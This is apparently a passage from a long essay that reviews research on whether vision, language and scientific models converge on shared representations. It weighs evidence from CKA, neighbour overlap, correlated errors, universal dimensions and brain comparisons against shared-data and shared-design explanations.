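The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned images. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure of global structure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models about which inputs were close together, but not about the distances between inputs, even close ones.

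Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs they represent as close together. They consider it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation. Identical geometry would guarantee the same neighbours, but networks can share neighbours without sharing the rest of their geometry.

The correction may cause part of this result. Shi, Han and colleagues pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the layers with the highest chance scores can set the threshold, even if other layers produced the best real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Their corrected scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the larger model appears to agree less. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from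 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right, since a result that depends on how researchers search the layers can't settle it.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise a different doubt about the effect of width. Real activations are highly structured, and in the 30 models they examined, representations did not move closer to right angles with each other as width increased. The directions that sparse autoencoders found did move closer, which should reduce interference between features and could make wide networks genuinely more alike. This challenges the explanation of the width effect more than the correction for it, because the correction's threshold comes from shuffling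 the networks' own activations and doesn't assume that they are random.

### What happens with 15 million images

Neighbour overlap remained after the correction, but only in a collection of 1,024 inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues looked for the neighbours of the same images and captions in much larger collections. The table shows the agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

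| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 inputs | Among 15 million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

For ten neighbours in the larger collection, the two models would share fewer than one in a million by chance, so the remaining agreement is not due to chance. But they now share fewer than one in a hundred. In the examples the researchers looked at, most of the surviving matches were near-duplicate images that their filter had missed.

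They explain the drop using a picture of a car as an example. In a small collection, the closest match for both models may be another car, because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, and the language model can find a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they belong to different images.

Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35–62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so the collapse affects comparisons between different types of input. Agreement between language models and models of video or sound also fell as the collections grew, though the researchers tested these pairs on at most 100,000 items.

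Measured agreement also depends on what share of the collection counts as neighbours. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs, but a tiny fraction of 15 million. When the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection as it grew, agreement between the vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that the models share coarse categories but not fine detail. On this view, the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was fairly coarse, since it concerned the nearest 1% of a small and varied collection.

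Shi and colleagues agree that at least part of the collapse comes from scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection. So the two groups disagree less about the facts than about what counts as convergence. The drop to 0.008 is strong evidence against convergence between images and text if convergence requires agreement at every distance, but it is not evidence against it if networks only have to put the same broad kinds of thing together.

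The large collections contain no labels, so Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, in which every picture belongs to a named category. They gave the pictures captions of up to 500 words and checked whether the models put all the distances between pictures in the same order. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Measured by CKA, it was 83–92%, because CKA depends mainly on a few dominant differences. Longer captions improved agreement until they reached 100–250 words and then made little difference, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain the whole gap.

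Another of their results fits less well with the idea that the models share only coarse categories. When they compared pictures within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the vision and language models agreed 77–85% as well as two vision models did. For the average positions of whole categories, the figure was about 84%. Relative to two vision models, then, the vision and language models agreed nearly as well about fine differences within a category as about the categories themselves.

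The researchers also tested the prediction that better language models will increasingly agree with vision models. They compared 55 language models with the vision model DINOv2. When they ranked the language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement levelled off among recent models. The earlier upward trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. Using the same vision model for every comparison could have limited the agreement, but it also levelled off with larger versions of DINOv2.

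### Directions between concepts

All these measures depend on which inputs are close together or how close they are. In September 2026, Shang, Tang and colleagues proposed comparing the directions between inputs instead (*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*). Two maps of a city may have different margins and orientations, but once one is rotated to match the other, the direction from the station to the museum should be the same on both.

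They studied 44 networks, of which 25 process images and 19 process text. They compressed the activations to a common number of dimensions, evened out their spread, and used some of the inputs to find the single rotation that best fitted one network to another. On the remaining inputs they computed

$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two networks' vectors for input $i$. For a concept such as "dog", they used the average vector of all its examples. The table also shows how well the positions themselves agreed after the same rotation.

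| What they compared | Two language models | Two vision models | Vision and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions between concepts | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Directions between single images or captions | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Positions of concepts | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The directions had almost nothing in common in untrained networks, so the agreement comes from training, not from the rotation. It also does not depend on the vision model having learned from captions. DINO, which learned from images alone, agreed with a language model about as well as CLIP did, which learned from images paired with text (0.306 and 0.311 for single inputs).

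A cosine of 0.91 corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees, and a cosine of 0.49 to about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so two directions 61 degrees apart are much more similar than expected by chance, but still far from the same.

The contrast between directions and positions may matter less than it seems to. If one network's vectors equal the other's plus a fixed shift, all the directions match even though all the positions differ. The researchers restored each network's own average activation before comparing positions, which introduces such a shift. CKA removes the average first, so a low score for positions doesn't imply a low CKA.

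Shang and colleagues see their result as support for a shared model of reality, but it doesn't contradict the collapse in neighbour overlap. Averaging over all the examples of a concept removes the fine detail on which vision and language models disagreed, and agreement was lower for single inputs. Shang and colleagues didn't measure neighbour overlap or CKA on their networks, so nobody knows yet whether the directions agree where those measures show little agreement.

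### Criteria of different strictness

Shi and colleagues think the parties reach conflicting conclusions because some use stricter criteria than others. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the first also meets the second. Having the same distances is stronger than having the same order of distances, which is stronger than having the same neighbours. The theory behind the Platonic hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, but the main evidence for the hypothesis is agreement on neighbours, which is close to the weakest criterion.

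The order of distances can be the same even when the distances aren't. A thermometer with unevenly spaced marks can still rank the days of the week correctly from coldest to warmest. Shi and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a simplified setting, where two networks learn from the same source but with different training objectives. As the data grow, a squared distance $D$ in one network corresponds to

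$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

in the other, where $t$ is a setting of the training procedure. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order never changes, so the networks agree on every neighbour, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they have. Two networks could therefore learn exactly the same relations and still fail the stricter test. Whether real networks differ for this reason is uncertain, because experiments on trained networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions.

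Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation of why networks might agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They suppose that all networks represent the same few attributes of each object, but that each network gives the attributes its own directions and strengths and adds some noise. Objects that share many attributes will then be neighbours in every network, although their exact distances will vary. As evidence, they report that agreement is higher for common words, for which networks have more data, and that networks often agree more after a sparse autoencoder has rewritten their activations. The second finding is weaker evidence, because using the same kind of tool on both networks could itself add some agreement.

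In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues note that neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them, so either difference could explain why the two measures sometimes give different results. To separate these differences, which earlier work had combined, they devised a global measure that ignores distances. They built each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that each pair of networks shared. After the shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed more than expected by chance, and larger models generally agreed more. They conclude that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

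That conclusion depends on the tree providing different evidence from the neighbours, which it mostly doesn't. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues calculated that such links make up about 88% of those that the vision and language models share. This would also explain why the two measures were so closely correlated (0.968) across the 204 pairs. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but there is no established trend with model size.

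You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. They gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\ln(D_A/D_B)|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances in the two networks, adjusted for overall scale, and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. With $\tau = 0.1$, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to about 0.39, and 35–39% of the original agreement remained. With $\tau = 0.01$, a 1% difference reduces the weight to about 0.37, and 5–6% of the agreement remained. The trend with model size also became flatter as the tolerance shrank.

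### Why the verdict depends on the measure

Perrin's evidence would have failed these tests too. His highest and lowest values of Avogadro's number, 75 and 60, would get a weight of 0.11 with $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero with $\tau = 0.01$. Nobody regarded that difference as a failure, because it was small compared with the differences possible under the rival hypothesis.

Comparisons between networks lack a rival hypothesis of that kind. Shuffling the captions shows how much agreement to expect if the two networks were unrelated, which hardly anyone believes. A more serious rival is that any competent way of sorting photographs will put cars with cars and dogs with dogs, whatever else it does. Researchers need to know how much overlap that hypothesis predicts before they can treat 0.16 as strong evidence against it. The overlap between two vision models gives an upper reference point but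 not this lower one.

Perrin's theory also specified in advance that a single number had to match. Researchers who compare networks have to choose how many neighbours to consider, how large a collection to use, which layers to compare and whether distances count, and each choice can change whether the networks appear to agree. The theory of Huh and colleagues does specify one comparison, between whole tables of similarities, but the evidence for agreement on that comparison is the weakest and most disputed.

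A rule for converting one network's distances into another's could serve the same purpose as Perrin's equations. It would have to come from what researchers know about the training procedure, as in the simplified case that Shi and colleagues analysed. If researchers instead chose the rule afterwards to make the distances match as well as possible, that choice would produce some of the agreement.

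So far, there is good evidence for only a limited form of the convergence argument's first premise. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text group many of the same broad kinds of things together, and networks trained on the same type of input agree in much finer detail. The claim that all these networks are approaching one representation goes beyond this evidence.

Even perfect agreement would not show what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical commentary, raises the disjunction problem. Suppose two networks group foxes photographed at dusk with dogs. They might represent dogs and make the same mistake about foxes, or they might correctly represent a broader category that includes both. Their tables of similarities would be identical in either case, so comparing the tables could not distinguish the two.

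## What networks share besides the world they represent

Two networks that both group foxes with dogs may have made the same mistake. If so, something they share other than the facts about foxes probably explains why they agree. It could be the photographs they learned from, their architecture, their training task, an earlier model they both descend from, or the test researchers used to compare them. Finding a shared factor weakens the evidence their agreement can provide, because a possible shared error limits the likelihood ratio however many networks agree. It doesn't prove that the feature is an artefact, since networks can also learn a real feature from shared data.

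### Training data and training tasks

Developers train large language models on much of the same text. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also learned from Wikipedia and books. A false belief common on the web could therefore end up in all of these models.

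To measure the effect of shared data, the researchers trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and varied the share of training examples each pair had in common from none to all. They tested image classifiers, small language models and a network that compresses and rebuilds images. Agreement between the networks, measured by CKA, increased with the overlap. The image-compressing network was a partial exception, possibly because it was too small to learn much.

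Even the networks with no training examples in common learned from two halves of one collection. The experiment therefore shows the effect of sharing particular pictures, but not the effect of sharing a collection shaped by the habits of the people who assembled it.

The researchers also tested the effect of the training task separately. They made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, then trained pairs of networks on the same images while varying how much their labels overlapped. In some pairs, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In others, the labels partly overlapped, or both networks learned to name the shape, digit and colour together. The more the labels overlapped, the more the networks agreed. Sharing a task can therefore make networks more alike even when the data stay the same.

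Li, Vu and colleagues compared these effects by calculating how much information the overlap gives about the CKA score. The result was 0.36 for data, 0.57 for tasks and 0.75 when both changed together. These values don't show that tasks have a larger effect than data, because a factor gets a high value if agreement follows it reliably, even if agreement rises only slightly, and because the value for tasks came from a different set of images.

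### Architecture

Models used in chemistry and materials science allow a comparison that doesn't involve photographs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 59 such models. Some read a molecule as a string of letters, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. On materials similar to those in their training data, models with different architectures but the same data agreed more than models with the same architecture but different data.

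On large molecules unlike most of the training data, by contrast, models with the same architecture agreed most. Nearly all the models performed badly while representing almost the same information. They agreed because they all missed the same things. Someone who tested them only on these molecules might have mistaken this agreement for convergence on the nature of matter.

On familiar materials, models that predicted energies more accurately also agreed more with the best model, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. But most of these models learned energies from simulations that approximate how electrons behave, and the researchers measured accuracy against the same kind of simulation. If the approximation is wrong for some materials, models that score better will agree more closely on the wrong energies.

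Good performance also didn't always bring agreement. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and they note that another model did much better on a more varied test.

### Descent from an earlier model

Developers often build a new model from an old one. They may train the old model further on new data (fine-tuning) or train a new model to imitate it (distillation). Features can then pass from the old model to the new one, as copying errors pass from one manuscript to another.

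*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared image models on pictures of galaxies and found an effect of distillation. In the DINOv3 family, several models of different sizes learned from one fixed teacher. The larger ones agreed more with the teacher but less with other models. Researchers who counted each of these models as independent evidence would mostly be counting the teacher several times.

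Deriving one network from another can affect one measure of their agreement and not another. Shang and colleagues found that fine-tuning preserved the similarity of positions but reduced the similarity of directions, while a form of distillation that copies the relations between inputs did the reverse.

Related models can also be hard to identify. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two Llama models, one of which seems to be based on the other, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. Different company names are therefore weak evidence that two models are independent.

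### Test inputs and measuring tools

Researchers choose the inputs on which they compare networks, and an easy set can make almost any two networks look alike. For example, any competent network will separate animals from vehicles.

The measuring tool can also create agreement, so researchers often test it on untrained networks. The results of these tests conflict across measures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike by CKA than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), whereas the directions that Shang and colleagues measured agreed only after training. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found both patterns in one pair of models. CKA was about 0.81 for the untrained versions and 0.01 for the trained ones, but neighbour overlap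 was about 0.05 for the untrained versions and 0.18–0.30 for the trained ones.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Shared mistakes are a more direct test of whether two models are independent than shared correct answers are. Two models may both output Canberra as the capital of Australia because it is the capital, but that fact can't explain why two models would both output Sydney.

Kim and colleagues took language models' answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

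| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models' agreement on their mistakes was about 7 percentage points higher when they shared a developer and about 8 points higher when they shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. This weakens the convergence argument, which relies most on agreement among the best models.

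However, random guessing is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 80% of people who get a question wrong choose Sydney, and the other two wrong options attract 10% each. Two of these people choosing independently would agree 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time, which is more than the HELM average. Mistakes in the answer key would also create apparent shared errors, since two models that gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. This could explain part of the link with accuracy, because good models get few sound questions wrong, so faulty questions make up more of their supposed mistakes.

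Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting answers in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated the figure to expect by chance from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers. They then computed

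$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

A value of zero means no more agreement than expected. The average was about 0.14 both for pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts were most similar in meaning and for those whose answers were least similar.

They also measured how similarly two models write by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their texts together. After they removed the effect of character frequency, the average measure of shared mistakes fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Models that write differently therefore share fewer mistakes, but they still share some.

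Part of this excess may come from questions that are hard for all models. Suppose two models each get half the questions wrong, and choose the same wrong answer half the time when both are wrong. If their mistakes were spread across the questions independently, both would be wrong on a quarter of the questions and at least one would be wrong on three-quarters. They would share a wrong answer on 1/6 of the questions that at least one gets wrong. If the same half of the questions is hard for both, that figure rises to 1/2 and κ to 0.4, although neither model has become more likely to choose the other's wrong answer when both are wrong. Finding the same questions hard is also a kind of dependence, but it is less worrying than a tendency to choose the same wrong answers.

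The correction also leaves open why a wrong answer is tempting. Sydney may tempt people because it is Australia's largest city, and language models because they were all trained on text that mentions it more often than Canberra. If the training text is the reason, the correction removes some of the shared error that researchers wanted to find. Either way, the models' answers are not independent evidence.

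### Errors in forecasts

Forecasts seem to avoid the problem of tempting options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 already settled questions. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. The models' errors correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models act almost as one source.

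These correlations are less informative than they look, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. If three people independently give an unlikely event a probability of 0.1 and it happens, all three have an error of −0.9, even though their forecasts may have been sensible.

This effect alone can produce correlations as high as the ones Spiro found. Suppose 40% of questions end in "yes", so the outcomes have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Two forecasters give random numbers with a variance of 0.04, without looking at the questions or at each other's answers. Each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28, and the covariance between the two sets of errors is 0.24, so the correlation is 0.24/0.28, or 0.86. A better test would check whether one model's forecast helps predict another's among questions with the same outcome and similar available evidence.

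All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which suggests a shared bias. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning with human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. The models' bias also varied by topic in much the same way as the bias of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87), so the models may have learned it from human writing. But the comparison covers only five topics, and surprising outcomes could have pushed the human and model errors in the same direction.

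### What wrong answers reveal about features

Shared mistakes matter most when researchers treat networks as instruments that measure the world. If several models tend to give the same false answers, their agreement on a true answer is weaker evidence that it is true. But an answer comes at the end of a long computation, and two models can reach the same answer through different internal steps.

Usama and Chang compared the activations of 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The activations were more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the pattern was reversed. Pairs of models also had more similar activations on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

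Similar activations evidently don't guarantee similar answers. In one study, models agreed much more in earlier layers (0.875) than in later ones (0.274), which suggests that they process a problem similarly at first and differently later. CKA can be high even for untrained networks, so some of the early agreement may not come from learning.

Correlated errors show that something connects the models' outputs, but not that a shared feature causes the errors. To show that a feature causes them, researchers would have to find it in both models, change it, and see whether the shared mistake disappears from both. Conversely, two models that make quite different mistakes could still have learned many features from the same source.

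### Universal dimensions in 162 vision models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that shared design and data don't explain agreement. It compared 162 image models on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects in 1,854 categories. The photographs came from THINGS, a collection that developers don't commonly use for training.

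They approximated each model's table of similarities, $S$, with 50 dimensions,

$$S \approx WW^{\mathsf T}$$

where each column of $W$ is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to pictures of food, for example. Two photographs come out as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions.

Next, the researchers paired each dimension with one dimension in every other model. The universality of a dimension $w$ is the average of

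$$\cos^2(w, w')$$

over its partners $w'$ in the other models, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The score would be 1 if every model had exactly the same dimension. Actual scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Since independent runs on a single model typically agreed at about 0.84, the highest score was about 64% of what was realistically possible.

When people looked at the photographs with the highest weights on each dimension, they found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food. The interpretable dimensions specific to a few models more often reflected colour or texture.

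The researchers then tried to explain why some models have more universal dimensions than others. Accuracy and size were almost unrelated to universality. The researchers also compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | Models | Effect on average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | No reliable difference |
| Training task, with the same images | 25 | Clear differences, but all scores low |
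| Method of learning without labels | 10 | A large difference that could be due to chance |
| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 | No reliable difference |
| Size of the image collection | 12 | No difference |
| Choice of web image collection | 7 | Scores unusually similar |
| Subject of the photographs | 4 | Lowest after training on faces only |

Mahner and colleagues suggest that universality is a general property of successful visual learning. They conclude that no single difference in architecture, objective or training data accounts for it.

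Some of these comparisons are too small to rule out an effect, since with nine or ten models even a large difference can fail to be statistically significant. The comparisons also use each model's average agreement with all the others, which could hide the influence of architecture. Suppose half the models had one architecture and half another, with an average agreement of 0.40 within each half and 0.04 between them. Every model would average about 0.22, so comparing the two architectures would show no difference, even though agreement depended almost entirely on whether two models shared an architecture.

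Shared architecture probably isn't the main cause of the agreement. The collection contains 99 convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and only 51 transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another. If models agreed mainly with others of their own type, the convolutional networks should have scored higher because they had more potential partners, but they didn't reliably do so.

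### Comparisons with brains

Universal dimensions also resemble patterns in macaque brains. Mahner and colleagues used their models to predict recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. Models with more universal dimensions made better predictions (a correlation of 0.74). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the recordings better than the other half.

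Human judgements gave a similar result. People looked at three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. The universal half of the dimensions predicted their choices correctly 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The difference is modest, but the researchers report that the link between universality and human judgements remained after they allowed for how strongly each model sorts photographs by category.

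Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, had already found much the same thing with a different method. They took more than 200,000 dimensions from image networks and measured how well each could be predicted from other networks' activations and, separately, from the brain activity of eight people who had viewed 872 photographs in an fMRI scanner.

Researchers studied three groups of neural networks: 20 that differed only in their random seed, 19 with different architectures, and 9 with different training tasks. In each group, most dimensions were peculiar to one network, but a few occurred in nearly all of them and matched brain recordings unusually well. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its overall similarity to the brain. Hardly any dimensions both matched the brain well and appeared only in networks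 with a particular architecture or training task.

Chen and Bonner considered whether these matches come from the photographs alone. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, because natural images produce regular patterns even in random filters. But these dimensions matched the brain much less well, so training must contribute something. They also got similar results when they paired dimensions one to one, so the flexibility of their prediction method doesn't explain the match.

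Comparing a neural network with a brain is a much more independent test than comparing it with another network, because macaques don't learn from labelled web images or from a training objective that a programmer chose. The match between universal dimensions and macaque brains makes it unlikely that these dimensions are merely a quirk of one dataset or piece of software.

### A cause common to all the models

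Changing one factor within a group of models can show whether that factor explains differences between them, but it can't show the effect of a factor that is the same in all of them. If every kitchen in a town uses the same contaminated water, comparing gas stoves with electric ones won't reveal why everyone is ill.

Nearly all the models in these studies learned from photographs that people had chosen to take, keep and share. The seven web collections that Mahner and colleagues compared differ in many ways, but people selected the subjects in all of them. Models trained on these collections could therefore score similarly because of the structure of the world or because of photographers' habits.

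Models can share an architecture and training images and still have low universality. The 25 models trained on different tasks had both in common, but their tasks were narrow, such as removing noise from a picture or estimating depth. Groups of these models averaged universality scores of only 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole collection. Models trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest among the 25.

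Among the four models that differed only in their training photographs, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. The faces-only model had not been trained to distinguish most of the objects in the test, so its low score is unsurprising. Still, the choice of photographs can roughly halve universality, which limits the claim that training data make no difference. Large web collections may give similar results because they are all varied in the same way.

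This problem partly affects the comparison with brains too. Macaques and humans inherited similar visual systems from common ancestors. Human vision influences which scenes people photograph and how they label them, and networks learn from those photographs and labels. The way primates see could therefore be a common cause of the patterns in macaque brains and in networks.

Mahner and colleagues also report that further training on human similarity judgements made eight of nine models more universal. They take this as evidence that universal dimensions reflect something biological vision also captures. The result fits equally well with the suggestion that models agree because people selected what they learn. The researchers say that their collection of models favours those suited to tasks people find useful, and that they tested only everyday objects. Replacing the THINGS photographs with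 cluttered scenes from another image collection largely preserved the ranking of the models, but those scenes also showed objects that people use.

### More independent designs

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce what the compared systems share, though so far each has left an important common factor in place.

| Design | What it helps rule out | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
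| Separate training data | Quirks of one collection | Separate halves of one collection, and different web collections |
| Non-human sensors | Habits of photographers | Telescope data, mostly shown to models trained on photographs |
| Different objectives | Effects of one task | Many tasks, mostly using photographs |
| Animal brains | Effects of datasets and training software | Human and macaque brains, tested with photographs chosen by people |

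The chemical models are a promising case because some of them differ in data, input format and objective at once. Edamadaka and colleagues compared models trained on strings of letters with models trained on the positions of atoms. By a measure based on nearest neighbours, some of these pairs agreed more about small molecules than any language and vision models had in the original study by Huh and colleagues. Photographers' choices of what to photograph can't explain this agreement, because neither kind of model learned from photographs.

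But both formats record which atoms a molecule contains. Models could agree to some extent by grouping molecules with similar atoms, without representing anything deeper about how matter behaves. Comparing the models only on molecules that have the same atoms in different arrangements would test this.

Astronomers use sensors that work very differently from human eyes. Borrell and colleagues used visible and infrared images from several telescopes, and spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. An image and a spectrum of the same galaxy have almost nothing in common number by number, but both depend on its stars, gas and distance.

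Researchers tested 11 families of models without training them further on astronomy. They could generally read a galaxy's mass, distance and rate of star formation more easily from the activations of larger models. Models that made these properties easier to read also agreed more about which galaxies had similar activations, even when one model received images and the other spectra. Agreement measured with CKA showed no such trend. Physical measurements give this comparison an outside standard, which comparisons of ordinary photographs usually lack.

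The test used data from non-human sensors, but nearly all of the image models had been trained mainly on ordinary pictures, and researchers converted the telescope data into three-colour images for them. The model for spectra was an important exception, since it had not been trained on any ordinary photographs. A stronger test would train several networks from random weights on data from different instruments, and then compare them on galaxies absent from all of their training data.

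For animal brains, the next step is to look beyond primates. Octopuses would provide more independent evidence than macaques, because octopus eyes evolved separately from ours. Researchers would also need to test them on scenes that matter to an octopus, since images of kitchen tools and vehicles would again favour human categories.

The most informative experiment would change several factors at once. One network could learn to predict the next frame of infrared video from randomly placed cameras, while another learned to name objects in ordinary photographs. The two would share no photographers, labels or earlier model. If both developed the same dimensions, and those dimensions also appeared on randomly chosen scenes, human selection of images would be a much less plausible explanation. Both networks would still learn by gradually adjusting weights to reduce an error, so researchers would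 need to study animal brains, or machines that learn very differently, to test whether that method is responsible.

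## What kind of realism the agreement could support

Suppose the infrared network and the photograph network developed the same dimensions. The dimensions might be divisions in nature that any good learner would find, or standard components that this kind of training builds. Perhaps only the relations among them are real. The dimensions might also be just a convenient way to describe both networks. The table lists these conclusions from strongest to weakest, with what each needs besides agreement.

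| Conclusion | What it needs besides agreement |
|---|---|
| Networks find objective divisions in the world | The divisions come from the world and not from how people collected the data, and something links the network's states to them |
| Features form natural kinds across networks | One mechanism in the networks holds the properties of such features together |
| Only structure is real | The same relations hold however researchers choose to describe the activations |
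| Features are useful descriptions | The description helps with a stated purpose |

### Objective divisions in the world

The Platonic hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is the best-known version of the strongest conclusion. *The Concept of Representation in ML* distinguishes a modest reading of it, that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data, from a strong reading, that they recover the structure of reality itself.

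*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different systems share a structure of meanings but finds the Platonic claim unmotivated. It objects in part to the idea that networks converge on $P(Z)$, which Huh and colleagues define as the probability distribution over events in the world. A distribution is a fact about how often things happen, so representations can converge only on some representation of it. The obvious candidate is the table in Huh and colleagues' theory that records how much more often than chance two events occur together.

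That table's entry for lightning and thunder is the same as its entry for thunder and lightning, so it can't show which causes the other. Two worlds with different causes but the same frequencies would produce the same table. Williams and colleagues ask whether language models represent causal facts about things or only the way words are distributed, and convergence on such a table would not answer their question.

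The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes the more specific claim that the world has parts that many different learners would summarise in the same way, roughly with the concepts people already use. *Natural Latents* (2025) provides some of the mathematics. A latent is a quantity that a model infers but doesn't observe. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observed parts of the world. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, and if either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

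For example, a factory makes two types of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. Two people each toss the same coin 100 times. The coin's type screens off one set of tosses from the other. Either set also reveals the type almost perfectly, because a 70% coin gives fewer than 50 heads in less than one in 10,000 such sets. If each person tossed the coin only once, its type would still screen off one result from the other, but nobody could work out the type from a single toss.

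Suppose two learners make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. One uses the natural latent $\Lambda$, and the other uses some latent $M$ that also screens off $X_1$ from $X_2$, meaning that the two are independent given $M$. If $\Lambda$ could still vary once $M$ was fixed, $X_1$ would determine its value and so provide information about $X_2$, which independence rules out. Therefore $M$ determines $\Lambda$. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and the learners can translate between them.

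*Natural Latents* gives two intuitive reasons to expect real networks to use natural latents, though the theorem doesn't show that they do. A system that has to make predictions through a narrow channel should keep the smallest quantity sufficient for those predictions, and one that can't rely on any single input should track information available from many inputs.

The theorem also takes the observations as given. Suppose one of the agencies supplying a photo collection prints a grey border down both sides of its pictures. Either border reveals whether the picture came from that agency, and once this is known, one border gives no further information about the other. Whether the agency supplied the picture is therefore a natural latent of the borders. Two networks that agreed on it would have found something true about the collection, but hardly a division in nature.

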